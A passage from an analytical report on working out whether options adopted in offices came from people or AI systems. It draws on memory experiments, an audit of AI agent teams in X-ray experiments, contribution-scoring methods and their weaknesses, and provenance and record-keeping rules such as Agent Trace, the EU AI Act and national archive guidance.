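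Each participant worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans or how to protect a company's employees from phishing emails, and entered five ideas of one to three words for each. For half of the problems, they had to think of the ideas themselves. For the other half, they used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 mini and could only paste in its text and delete parts of it. Participants therefore picked the AI ideas from the chatbot's output, much as the permit official picks from a list.

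Participants then wrote a sentence explaining each of their 40 ideas, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot. This produced all four combinations of human or AI idea and human or AI explanation. For example, one person took "promote eco-friendly materials" from the chatbot and had it write the explanation too. Another thought of having each student in a group write one paragraph of an essay, but had the chatbot explain why this was fair.

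About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether the idea had been their own or had come with AI support, did the same for the sentence itself, and rated their confidence. Few participants had expected a memory test. When Zindulka and colleagues asked them to guess the purpose of the second session, only 18 mentioned remembering their earlier ideas.

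| Idea | Sentence | Named the idea's source correctly | Named the sentence's source correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people took an idea from the AI system and wrote it up themselves, they identified its source correctly only 38 percent of the time, which is below the 50 percent expected by chance. In the other 62 percent of cases, they said the idea was their own.

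Zindulka and colleagues also express these results as odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The odds were about 12 to 1 (92.4 to 7.6) with no AI involved and about 0.6 to 1 (37.7 to 62.3) with an AI idea and a human sentence, a fall of 95 percent. With a human idea and an AI sentence, the odds fell by 86 percent. These falls look larger than the drop in accuracy, from 92 percent to 38 and 64 percent respectively, but they describe the same results.

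Memory was better when the idea and the sentence had the same source. Zindulka and colleagues conclude that consistent ways of working support memory. Another possibility is that people were guessing from the sentence. In the second session they saw only the sentence, and 58 percent said they had used clues such as tone, grammar or length. Someone who recognizes her own style and assumes the idea was hers too will be right exactly when the sources match.

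A statistical model of the answers fits this explanation fairly well. It estimates that when people recognized an item, they actually remembered who supplied the idea 39 percent of the time and who wrote the sentence 62 percent of the time. When they had forgotten, they tended to credit themselves with the idea and AI with the sentence.

People also overestimated how many sources they had named correctly, by an average of 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for sentences. For AI ideas that they had written up themselves, their confidence averaged 80 out of 100, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. An office therefore can't fix the problem by counting only the answers that people feel sure about.

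The experiment probably exaggerates how quickly an official would forget an important decision. Participants produced 40 short ideas in little more than an hour, had no stake in them and had no access to their chat logs, whereas the permit official may think about self-certification for weeks. But auditors and reporters often ask about decisions much more than a week later, and a busy official may sign dozens of memos in that time.

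### What this does to surveys and disclosure

If an office asked its staff at the end of the year which decisions had started with AI, their mistakes would not cancel out. Suppose the office made 100 decisions, 50 of the adopted options came from AI, and staff remember every decision but misremember the sources at the rates in the experiment.

If AI and staff each supplied 50 options, the true AI-origin share would be 50 percent. If staff wrote all the memos, they would correctly credit AI with about 19 of its options and wrongly credit it with about 4 of their own, so the survey estimate would be 23 percent. If AI wrote all the memos, staff would correctly credit it with about 40 of its options and wrongly credit it with about 18 of their own, and the estimate would be 58 percent.

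If an office gradually let AI take over its writing, the reported share could therefore rise from 23 to 58 percent because AI was writing more of the memos, even if the real source of the office's options stayed the same. The real rates in an office will differ from those in the experiment, but any survey that relies on memory could have this kind of bias, and the direction of the bias could change over time.

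Disclosure rules that require people to report AI use after the event have the same weakness. Zindulka and colleagues point out that courts may ask lawyers, months after they filed a document, which parts came from AI, and that journals may require statements about manuscripts written before the rules existed. They conclude that voluntary disclosure is unreliable even if everyone is honest. Some people also have reasons not to disclose. Zindulka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people felt little ownership of AI-written text but still didn't name AI as its author in public.

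People misremember AI ideas as their own and their own ideas as AI's, so stricter penalties for failing to disclose wouldn't solve the problem. Such penalties might encourage honest staff to declare AI help whenever they were unsure, even for their own ideas. Recording the source at the time of the decision avoids most of these errors, because nobody has to remember it later.

If the permit official picks self-certification from an AI system's list and writes the memo in her own words, she is close to the worst case in the experiment. If a reporter asks a week later whose idea it was, she may sincerely say it was hers.

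## Reconstructing origins from conversation logs and finished texts

People often misremember which ideas were theirs, so an auditor has to work from written records. These might be a log of the whole conversation, a prompt and the resulting text, or only the text. A complete log is best, and one laboratory kept one.

Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, traced ideas to decisions in three X-ray experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government research centre. One scientist directed a team of AI agents that mapped how nanoparticles line up in thin films. A lead agent took the scientist's instructions and passed work to four specialists: one ran the instrument, one analysed the X-ray images, one chose the next spot to measure, and one wrote live reports. The agents ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8. The three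 sessions took more than 50 hours of active work and produced 4,794 messages.

This is a single deployment, and a laboratory is very different from a permit office. But the agents repeatedly proposed actions that a person could accept, change or reject, so the question of whether an adopted option came from a person or from AI is much the same.

### From a remark to a decision

A newer Claude model, Opus 5.5, did the audit afterwards, in four steps:

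1. Two raters labelled each message by its main purpose, such as an idea, a decision, a finding or a question. Both were the same model with differently worded instructions, and neither saw who had sent the message.
2. Two passes read every message that might contain a contribution and listed the separate ideas, decisions, findings and corrections in it. If only one pass found an item, two of three verifiers had to confirm it.
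3. The pipeline linked each decision to the idea it took up and to any findings it relied on. Two of three verifiers had to agree that each link was real.
4. It searched forward from each idea for the message that adopted, postponed or rejected it, and matched decisions to the changes in computer code that carried them out.

An idea that several participants repeat or pass on counts once, and the credit goes to whoever raised it first. An instruction that raises a new action counts as both an idea and a decision, because its sender proposed the action and decided on it in one message.

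In one case, the scientist looked at a plot and remarked that measurement 460 seemed to have a peak that the others lacked. The lead agent agreed and asked the analysis agent to overlay that measurement with its neighbours. After its first script missed the peak, the analysis agent looked at the overlay as an image, saw roughly where the peak was, and wrote a second script to locate it. The team then used the peak to steer the experiment. The audit credits the scientist with the idea. A comparison of texts would have given the scientist almost no credit, because the scientist had typed a short remark and the agents had written all the code.

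### The unit decides who seems to lead

Luthra and colleagues published enough counts to describe the same session in several ways. These figures are for the third and most complex experiment. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models process. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| What the auditor counts | Scientist | Lead agent | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
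| Tokens written | under 1% | 86% | 14% |
| Messages sent | 17% | 72% | 11% |
| Messages whose main purpose was an idea | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Separate ideas proposed | 21% | 56% | 23% |
| Ideas adopted | 27% | 55% | 19% |
| First decisions on ideas | 40% | 53% | 7% |
| First decisions on somebody else's idea | 51% | 44% | 5% |

The scientist looks like the largest source of ideas in the third row and the smallest in the fourth. The difference comes from how the participants write. The scientist's messages averaged a little over 20 tokens, about one sentence, and usually did one thing. The lead agent's averaged about 2,000 tokens. A progress report of that length can contain several suggestions, but an auditor labeling messages by their main purpose still counts it as a progress report. The lead agent proposed 283 ideas but wrote only 42 messages that were mainly ideas.

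The other two sessions had the same pattern. Across all three, the lead agent proposed 49 to 57 percent of the ideas and the scientist 20 to 21 percent, although the scientist wrote 58 to 72 percent of the messages whose main purpose was to propose an idea. Counting separate ideas is the better measure of agenda control because it includes options proposed in messages with another main purpose, such as a suggestion in the ninth paragraph of a report.

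The published counts also give something close to an AI-origin share. Agents proposed 73 to 77 percent of the ideas the team adopted, depending on the session. This is a share of ideas, not decisions, since one decision can draw on several ideas. The share would have been higher if the team had adopted everyone's ideas at the same rate, but it adopted about 80 percent of the scientist's ideas and about 65 percent of the lead agent's.

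The decisions show that the scientist had a larger part in the experiments than that figure alone would suggest. Of the ideas settled by someone other than their proposer, the scientist settled 51 to 55 percent and the lead agent 35 to 44 percent. The scientist often chose from the lead agent's ideas, as the permit official does, and 41 to 56 percent of the scientist's decisions took up one of them. Another 30 to 37 percent were instructions that raised and settled something in a single message.

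The 51 to 55 percent figure leaves out every idea settled by its own proposer, which is more than half of the settled ideas, so it is easy to misread. With those included, agents both proposed and first decided 50 to 56 percent of all settled ideas, and the scientist has no recorded part in either step. I wouldn't conclude that the scientist had lost control of half the experiment, because 39 to 54 percent of all contributions concerned running the system itself, such as getting programs to communicate, and the scientist could reverse a decision later. But the share of ideas that agents both propose and first decide would be useful for an office to track over several years, and none of the three indicators measures it.

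The scientist also influenced the work by noticing mistakes, a contribution that an AI-origin share would not count. For example, the lead agent had confirmed a setting that should have allowed measurements 0.01 mm apart, but the scientist saw in a plot that the points were still on a 0.05 mm grid. Another agent then found and fixed the fault in the code. The scientist was the first to catch between 9 and 20 percent of the errors in each session.

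Some published figures for "origin" measure voting weight rather than who proposed the options. MIT Media Lab's *Round 1* records a vote in a small prototype, in which one person and two AI models chose among four improvements to the prototype itself. The person voted for a public feed of the prototype's decisions, but both models voted to track audience engagement, and that option won. The page still gives an "Origin Split" of 33 percent human because the person held a third of the voting weight. MIT Media Lab's *Who Governs*, a cumulative page for the same prototype, gives the same headline figure for 16 decisions, although a person took part in only one of them and didn't change the result. Averaged over all 16, the human share of voting weight would be about 2 percent. For recent rounds, MIT Media Lab's *Decision Round Dashboard* names the AI model that generated the topic and lists the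 number of options, so the human share of proposals might well be zero.

### Can models judge who contributed what?

Models did nearly all of the labelling in the X-ray audit because reading 4,794 messages closely would take a person weeks. To test how much this mattered, Luthra and colleagues gave samples to two human annotators, whose initials match those of two of the paper's authors, and to two OpenAI models. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

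The pipeline's two raters agreed closely about the purpose of messages, with scores of at least 0.90. On a sample of 60 messages, chosen to include 17 hard ones, agreement with the pipeline was 0.68 and 0.71 for the OpenAI models and 0.44 and 0.48 for the two people, who scored 0.47 against each other. The pipeline therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, which is somewhat reassuring. The scores also mean that "main purpose" is a vague category and that the models' ratings are more like one another's than like the people's.

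The label "synthesis" shows how this can happen. The instructions said to apply it to any message that contained interpretation or judgment. The pipeline applied it to 90 percent of the sampled ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, while the two people applied it to 65 and 49 percent. The people tended to use it only when interpretation made up most of the message, while the models followed the rule more literally. A reader who sees "synthesis" in a chart may well assume the narrower human meaning.

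High agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) make this argument about AI systems that check research results in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, because two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree. Their proposed framework includes a report that attributes each decision to the human or the AI, and a person confirms the borderline items. This division of labour seems sensible for an office too, but they haven't tested how accurate the attributions are.

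The stricter check in the X-ray audit required an outside rater to accept every link in a chain, including who got the credit for each step. The two OpenAI models confirmed 84 and 87 percent of 450 randomly chosen decision chains, while a human annotator confirmed 8 of 13. Raters most often rejected the link between a decision and the idea it took up. This matters because an AI-origin share depends on that link. When Luthra and colleagues kept only the chains that both OpenAI models confirmed, the estimated share of decisions that drew on another participant's input fell from 42–52 percent to 37–46 percent. They report this stricter count for decisions and corrections, but not for the shares of ideas that each participant proposed.

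The general pattern therefore holds when the rater changes, but the exact percentages are less certain. The audit also covers only three sessions with one scientist, at one instrument and on one agent platform. A different scientist might have typed longer instructions or left more to the agents.

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) used models as raters on a more varied set of logs, 638 public conversations with commercial chatbots. Its method, CoTrace, splits each goal into requirements that a reader could check with a yes or no, such as including a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan. It then scores how much each earlier statement influenced each requirement. Chatbots accounted for 11 to 26 percent of the goal-shaping. They contributed more to the details, creating between a third and nearly half of the individual requirements in writing, data analysis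 and planning.

CoTrace would give the permit official more credit than an AI-origin share does. Suppose the rater counts her choice of self-certification as a new requirement. Her message gets the maximum influence score of 5 because it created the requirement, while the chatbot's list gets at most 3 because it only supplied the context. If nothing else counted, she would receive at least 5 ÷ 8, or about 63 percent, of the credit for an option she had not heard of before the chatbot listed it. That may be fair as a measure of responsibility, but it gives her far too much credit for setting the agenda.

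One participant in the CoTrace user study had the opposite complaint. This participant had used the chatbot's output as a list of options and picked from it, and felt that CoTrace missed "the cognitive work of choosing between the items." The X-ray audit avoids both problems by counting proposals and decisions separately instead of combining them into one score.

The choice of rating model can greatly affect the measured AI-origin share. GPT-5.2, the main rater, traced 37 percent of requirements to the chatbot's statements. In the same conversations, Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now very old model, traced 77 percent to them and extracted about 2.7 times as many requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger alternative, ranked conversations by the user's contribution in much the same order as GPT-5.2, with a correlation of 0.84. Still, an office that replaced its rating model mid-series could see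 its AI-origin share jump without any change in how its staff worked.

Kim and colleagues also added random errors to the ratings. Even when 30 percent of the labels were wrong, the chatbots' share of goal-shaping moved by less than one percentage point. But random errors largely cancel out, so this test doesn't rule out distortion from a consistent bias. In their error check, six of the nine wrong influence labels credited the wrong party. In some of these, the rater credited the user even though the chatbot had worked out the specifics of the user's broad request.

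How much agents say also affects what a rater can find. In simulations with Claude and Gemini models, assistants created 24.5 percent of the requirements when they could act without comment, and 42.9 percent when they had to send a message before each action. Kim and colleagues think the required messages gave the assistants more opportunities to propose things. The gap may also exist partly because CoTrace counts only what somebody states explicitly. If an agent picks a fee level and builds it into a form without saying so, a rater won't see that choice in the conversation.

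Even a good reconstruction doesn't settle how much credit a person deserves. Two graduate students used CoTrace to review the same coursework logs and found similar patterns of AI use, but for one student's work, one reviewer gave a grade of 0 and the other kept the original 100. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues more generally that a trace of contributions can't determine whether an AI contribution was legitimate or should reduce a professional's credit.

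### Scoring a text against its prompt

Often only one prompt and the text that followed survive. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score that estimates the human share from how much the prompt helps a language model predict the text. Amin and colleagues later tested this score.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability. With logarithms to base 2, a word with an even chance adds 1 unit, and a word with a chance of one in a thousand adds about 10. Adding up all the words gives the surprise of the whole text, and then:

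Human contribution = 1 − (surprise of the text given the prompt ÷ surprise of the text without the prompt)

If the prompt makes the text easy to predict, the reasoning goes, the person must have supplied most of what is in it. Xie and colleagues had models write texts from four kinds of input, and the scores fell as the person supplied less. Amin and colleagues got the same order when they repeated the test on 30 news articles:

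| What the person supplied | Average human score |
|---|---|
| A full draft to polish | 85% |
| A summary of the key ideas | 71% |
| A title | 54% |
| A subject | 49% |

Xie and colleagues also showed people pairs of cases and asked which had more human contribution. The score matched their answers for 96 percent of 1,500 pairs. However, the test left out close cases by including only pairs whose scores differed by more than 10 points. A deeper weakness, which Amin and colleagues point out, is that a person who supplied more information in these tests always supplied more of the substance too, so the results couldn't show which of the two the score was measuring.

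Xie and colleagues warn against equating the score with creativity or authorship, and note that selecting and editing AI text can be a significant creative contribution. The permit official's contribution was nearly all selection. Her request for four ways to cut the backlog hardly helps a model predict a memo about self-certification, so her score would be low even if she had spent a month weighing the four options.

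### Why a file number earns more credit than a decision

Amin and colleagues had models copy random codes into news articles. The codes are almost impossible to guess without the prompt and almost certain with it, so they carry a lot of information from the prompt but little substance. The researchers prove that a text's score is an average of its parts' scores, weighted by each part's share of the total surprise, regardless of the part's length or importance.

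Suppose the argument in a memo has 300 units of surprise without the prompt and 180 with it, which gives a score of 40 percent. The official then asks the AI system to include eight file numbers, which together have 100 units of surprise.

| | Without a prompt | With the full prompt | With the file numbers left out of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise of the argument | 300 | 180 | 180 |
| Surprise of the file numbers | 100 | 5 | 100 |
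| Total | 400 | 185 | 280 |
| Human score | | 54% | 30% |

The file numbers raise her score from 40 to 54 percent. If the auditor's copy of the prompt leaves them out, the same memo scores 30 percent.

The score also gives very little credit for decisions. A file number of eight random letters and digits has about 41 units of surprise. If a model assigns a 10 percent probability to "not" as the next word in "The permit is not granted", that word has about 3. Assuming the prompt makes both the file number and the word certain, an official gets more than twelve times as much credit for copying out the file number as for refusing the permit.

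The real effects were larger than in this example. Amin and colleagues added a line with eight codes to each of 300 finished news articles and, with each of seven models, scored the identical text against different versions of the prompt. Including the matching codes in the prompt raised every article's score, by an average of 32 to 51 points depending on the model. With different codes in the same format, the average score was 16 to 29 points lower than with the matching ones, which means that much of the credit came from exact copying.

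The gap grew when the models worked the codes into the articles as they wrote. This is why the same DeepSeek-V4-Flash articles could average 85 percent human with the full prompt and 15 percent with the codes left out. A software vendor with the complete log and an outside auditor with a partial one could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same text.

The codes also disrupted the ranking that had made the score look sound. On the 30 articles in the table above, adding eight codes to a title raised the score by 20 points, while replacing the title with a summary of the key ideas raised it by 17. The trick works best for people who contributed little. Adding codes to a text based on a full human draft gained nothing, since its score was already about as high as the codes could raise it.

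Amin and colleagues accept that the codes are information the person supplied, and that in a laboratory protocol an identifier might be the whole contribution. The same is true of the price in a bid or the limit in a permit rule. But the score doesn't distinguish a price that somebody thought hard about from a reference number that nobody will read. Masking all the numbers would stop this particular attack, but it would also remove the price.

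### With only the finished text

Xie and colleagues also have a version of the score for cases where the prompt is missing. It estimates the minimum a person must have contributed by assuming that a suitable prompt would have made each word easy to predict. It credits any remaining unpredictability to the person, so unusual text scores high whoever wrote it. When Amin and colleagues added eight random codes to each of 300 articles, the estimate rose for every article, and the average went from 36 to 68 percent.

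Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, studied 70 one-page research proposals by student teams, about half of whom had worked with AI. Their trained classifier correctly identified whether a team had used AI about 66 to 67 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. At that rate, it would misclassify about a third of an office's memos, and even a correct classification would show only that AI had been involved, not whether it had supplied the idea. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, also gave higher scores to the AI-assisted proposals, although human reviewers saw essentially no difference in quality. Model ratings may therefore be biased when AI helped produce the work, which is another reason to use them carefully.

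### Prompts that a machine could have written

Even a perfect score would be subject to the limit that Amin and colleagues proved for methods that use only the transcript. Suppose the permit official pastes in a page of arguments for self-certification and asks for a polished memo. The prompt and the memo are identical whether she developed the arguments over several years or got them from another chatbot five minutes earlier, so any such method must give both cases the same score. Misattribution can also happen without any cheating, because templates, search results and instructions that a vendor adds in the background all end up in prompts, and a likelihood score credits the user with them.

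Revision histories and logs from the earlier chat would rule out some of the possibilities. The X-ray audit had more of this evidence than most auditors will get, since it included the messages that agents sent one another. But it too began at the first logged message, so it would have credited the scientist with any suggestion they brought from a colleague or a different AI system.

The audit can also credit an agent with a person's idea. Before the sessions, domain scientists supplied guidance and examples for each agent's instruction files, which language models helped expand. When the lead agent proposed a way to analyse the images, it may have been repeating a scientist's advice from those files, and the audit would still have counted the idea as the agent's.

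## What an organization would have to record

The X-ray team could trace its decisions because it had kept every message. Most offices keep the signed document and perhaps a chat log that nobody has linked to it. TechTarget distinguishes an audit trail, which shows that a system made a recommendation and somebody approved it, from a decision trail, which also shows what the reviewer saw and what they accepted, rejected or edited. An office needs a decision trail to calculate the three indicators.

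### A sample record

No published standard seems to cover AI-drafted options in ordinary offices, so the ten fields below are a proposal. The entries describe the permit memo, with invented times and figures.

| Field | Entry for the permit memo | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Request as first written | 9:02, "Give me four ways to cut the permit backlog" | AI-origin share (she didn't name self-certification) |
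| Who raised the issue | The official, after complaints from builders | Separating the person who raised the issue from whoever drafted the answers |
| Every option generated | Self-certification, temporary reviewers, fast-track fee, online form | Benchmark for the first-option rate; whether AI wrote every option |
| First appearance and proposer of each | All four at 9:03, from the AI system (with model version) | AI-origin share |
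| Display order and default | In the order above, with no default | First-option acceptance rate |
| What she opened, and for how long | The list for 40 seconds, details of self-certification for 3 minutes, no other details | Interpreting the first-option rate |
| Each edit and its author | The official cut the job limit from $10,000 to $5,000 and reworded one other sentence | Edit distance and retention |
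| Adopted text | Signed memo of 400 words, 12 word edits from the AI draft | Edit distance, retention and draft-derived share |
| Reason given | "Fastest to start, no new staff" | Interpreting acceptances and rejections |
| Fallback outcome | No self-certification, and the backlog stays at four months | How much worse a draft she would have accepted |

This decision counts towards both the AI-origin share and the first-option acceptance rate, and its edit distance is 12 ÷ 400, or 3 percent. The other entries show that one edit halved the limit on job size, so the edit distance understates the official's influence on the rule. They also show that she never opened the details of the other three options, so her choice is only weak evidence that she preferred self-certification to them.

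The organization has to save the official's original request before the conversation moves on. By 9:10 she may be typing "write a memo on self-certification", and an auditor who sees only that prompt will credit her with the idea, even if the AI suggested it. The organization should also record the fallback before she decides, because once she has signed the memo, she has a reason to describe the alternative as terrible.

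The discarded options are the easiest to lose, since nobody needs them once the memo is written. Without them, an analyst can't tell how many options the official chose from, or whether she turned down a colleague's idea. The official should have to record her reason whether she accepts or rejects the AI system's proposal. In the Polish job centres, staff had to give a reason only when they changed the system's result.

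An office that wants only the three indicators could record just the request, the options in order with the proposer of each, the complete AI draft, and the adopted text. It would know how often its decisions started with AI but have little idea why.

Reading times are the weakest entry, because an open window doesn't prove that anyone is reading. Staff also have the most reason to dislike this entry. The US National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* includes a scenario in which an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. The security department suspects one employee of misusing resources, pulls that person's log and bases an investigation on it. A log that an office starts so it can study its decisions could also be used to investigate its staff.

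Measuring reading times in a voluntary study lasting a few weeks, and leaving them out of the permanent record, protects privacy better than the usual approach of publishing only totals. Totals protect people in a department with fifty decision-makers, but if the permit office has one head, its average reading time is her reading time. The office can also replace names with roles such as "decider" and "colleague", because the indicators depend on whether a person or an AI system wrote something and don't require names.

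### A general model of provenance

An office could keep these entries in a spreadsheet. If several departments or software vendors have to exchange them, a shared vocabulary helps, and the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published one in W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013). It has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea.
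- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organization or running software, so the term is much broader than "AI agent".

In the permit case, the request, the four options, the draft and the signed memo are entities. Prompting, reviewing the list, editing and signing are activities. The official and the AI system are agents. They are connected by a relation called delegation, which means that the AI system acts on her behalf and she keeps some responsibility for the result. The signed memo is a revision of the draft.

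Two further features suit option lists. A collection has its own history, separate from those of its members, so the record can show that an AI system wrote four options but a person put together the list, or the reverse. A bundle is a set of provenance statements with its own provenance, so it can show who or what recorded those statements. This matters if the AI system that drafted the options also records where they came from.

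PROV doesn't determine whether one thing influenced another. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint while making the picture, but most people wouldn't say the picture derives from it. PROV can record that the memo derives from the first option, but somebody has to establish this by other means. In the X-ray audit, outside raters rejected this kind of link most often.

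The relations in W3C's provenance model describe only what happened, but the fallback outcome is what would have happened if the person had refused. An office could record that outcome as an entity, since W3C allows imaginary entities, but it would have to invent a relation linking it to a refusal. Display order, defaults and reasons also need custom additions. Luthra and colleagues similarly criticize existing provenance frameworks for mostly capturing how a computation ran and leaving the reasoning and responsibility behind decisions less explicit.

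### Line-by-line records in software

Programmers have come closest to routinely recording AI contributions. They keep their code in version control systems, which store every saved version, and the command "git blame" lists who last changed each line. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that this command can't show whether a person or an AI system made the change.

*Agent Trace* (2026), from the AI code editor company Cursor, is an open specification for recording whether code came from people or AI. Each record identifies a file and a range of lines, and labels the contributor "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". It can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code. One sample record attributes lines 42 to 67 of a file to a particular version of Claude Opus 4.5. To find out who or what wrote a line, a programmer uses the blame command to find the version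 in which the line last changed, then looks up the record for that version. An optional fingerprint of the text helps to track code that moves.

For the permit memo, these records would give a good estimate of the draft-derived share. They would be less informative about editing, because "mixed" covers both AI text that a person edited and human text that an AI system edited. For example, an AI paragraph in which an official fixed a comma could get the same label as a paragraph that an official wrote and a chatbot polished.

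The specification has no fields for rejected options, the order in which they appeared or the reason for a choice. The linked conversation might include these details, but the link is optional, and the smallest valid record contains little more than a date, a file name and the fact that AI wrote lines 1 to 50. Cursor also leaves storage to whoever adopts the format, so the record may outlast the conversation it links to.

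Other projects record more of the process. *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) combines file attribution with a replayable record of the session that produced the code. The open-source tool agentdiff adds an excerpt of the prompt and a digital signature. In the Cursor forum thread *A local-first notebook for AI workflows that need an execution trail*, one developer proposed keeping specifications, reviews and the decisions that led to the code in a separate tool, linked from Agent Trace. That separation would also suit an office, since the history of an option differs from that of a sentence.

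This kind of tracking is new. Agent Trace is at version 0.1.0 and still open for comments, and Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, reported only early interest in April 2026. Code is also unusually easy to track, because supported coding agents tell Git AI which lines they wrote, so nobody has to guess from the style. When an official reads an AI's option on a screen and types it into a memo in her own words, nothing reports the AI's contribution, so every line would count as human.

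### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duties to log and oversee AI, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and certain AI systems in products that EU safety law covers. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties without rewording the three articles that matter most here:

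| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. The logs have to help people identify risks and major modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and check how it operates in use. The article doesn't specify a format or a general list of fields, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. It does list fields for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched,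 the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

Article 14, in the wording published by activemind.legal, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output, especially if it gives information or recommendations for human decisions. Nobody has to measure how often they accept those recommendations. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that a duty of awareness is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the design and context that lead people to rely too much on AI. An acceptance rate reported alongside the system's error rate would be firmer evidence of awareness than a training certificate.

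The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists separate duties for the organization that uses the system. The organization must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, tell workers before it uses a high-risk system at their workplace, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. The retention rule covers only logs the organization controls, so an office whose vendor holds the logs may have nothing to keep. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organizational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends evidence such as a named reviewer, the authority that person has, and what triggers an intervention.

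Keeping records for only six months is much too short for studying a gradual change. If an office switches to a new rating model in its third year, it will need to rescore old conversations with the new one. It could keep a small random sample of complete records from each year and delete the rest on schedule.

The permit official's assistant may not be high-risk. The 2026 regulation cites tools that score permit applications as an example of "other AI systems", outside the high-risk group, in which bias can arise. A system that suggests a general permit policy seems even less likely to count as high-risk, although its suggestions could affect every applicant in the city. Exemptions matter only for uses on the high-risk list, and the law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission's draft guidelines interpret them narrowly. For example, an exemption for preparatory tasks doesn't apply if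 the system is part of a larger one whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual.

### What archives keep

Laws on public records cover far more office work than the AI Act does, and archives have begun to apply them to prompts and drafts. If the permit office were part of a US federal agency, NARA's guidance would apply. Whether something counts as a federal record depends on what the agency did with it, such as whether staff relied on it for a decision, shared it or put it into an official system. A saved prompt that staff use for official purposes is likely to be a record, while search results nobody acts on and early drafts nobody circulates are likely not to be records.

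Under these rules, the three options that the official turned down could easily disappear. She relied on the whole list to make her choice, which is a good argument for treating all of it as a record. Even then, the agency might classify the list and the AI draft as "intermediary" records, which it may destroy as soon as the final document exists. By the afternoon, the agency could have lawfully deleted almost everything needed to calculate the indicators. It could also decide to keep more. NARA mentions that an agency might require staff who search for documents under freedom of information law to save their prompts, in case the agency has to explain the search later.

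Under the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, an agency may have to keep AI output as a major draft or supporting research if staff rely on it to make a decision or the matter is high-risk. The agency can usually discard prompts, but it may need to keep them for high-value records. If it finds in a risk assessment that it needs to keep prompts but can't, it should consider whether to use AI for that task at all. If it accepts an AI-generated document without further human review, it should also mark the document as AI-generated in its metadata, the descriptive information filed with it.

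That label would apply to a memo someone signed without reading, but not to the permit memo, because the official changed two sentences. The label records whether a person reviewed the text, not who proposed the policy.

The table shows the records an office could expect to have if it did only what each source calls for. The AI Act column applies to high-risk systems other than those used for remote biometric identification.

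| Field | Agent Trace | AI Act logs | NARA | National Archives of Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request as first written | Through an optional link | Not specified | If saved and used officially | For some high-value records |
| Who raised the issue | No | No | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Options not adopted | Through an optional link | Not specified | Often not | If they supported an important decision |
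| Proposer of the adopted option | Only who wrote the text | Not specified | No specific rule | AI label if nobody reviewed the text |
| Display order and default | No | Not specified | Only if the list survives | Only if the list survives |
| What the decider opened | No | Not specified | No | No |
| Edits and their authors | By range of lines | No | Drafts may go | Major drafts |
| Adopted text | In version control | No | Yes | Yes |
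| Reason given | No | No | Generally | Generally |
| Fallback outcome | No | No | No specific rule | No specific rule |

Both archives expect agencies to document important decisions, so a conscientious official might write down who raised the issue or what would happen otherwise. But neither archive requires this information in the form an analyst would need.

Anything an office keeps may also become public. In Britain, the ICO, which enforces freedom of information law, treats both the AI output that staff produce for work and their prompts as subject to that law. King County (2026), in Washington state, treats records from AI use on county business as public records that it must retain and may have to disclose. An official who wonders what would happen if the city abolished permits for small jobs may not type the question if she fears it could appear in a headline. Or she may ask it on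 her own phone. Either way, the office has a less candid discussion and a worse record.

This is a real problem, and publishing only totals doesn't solve it, because people can still request the underlying documents. An office could reduce it by keeping a one-line description of each option in the permanent file and keeping full conversations only for a random sample, for its auditors to review. If the law allows, it could also delay releasing those conversations until some time after the decision. EU institutions similarly publish their formal positions but keep much of the discussion behind them private. Secrecy has a drawback too, since it would have hidden the origin of Everett's drone letter.

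### Options from a phone, a meeting or another agent

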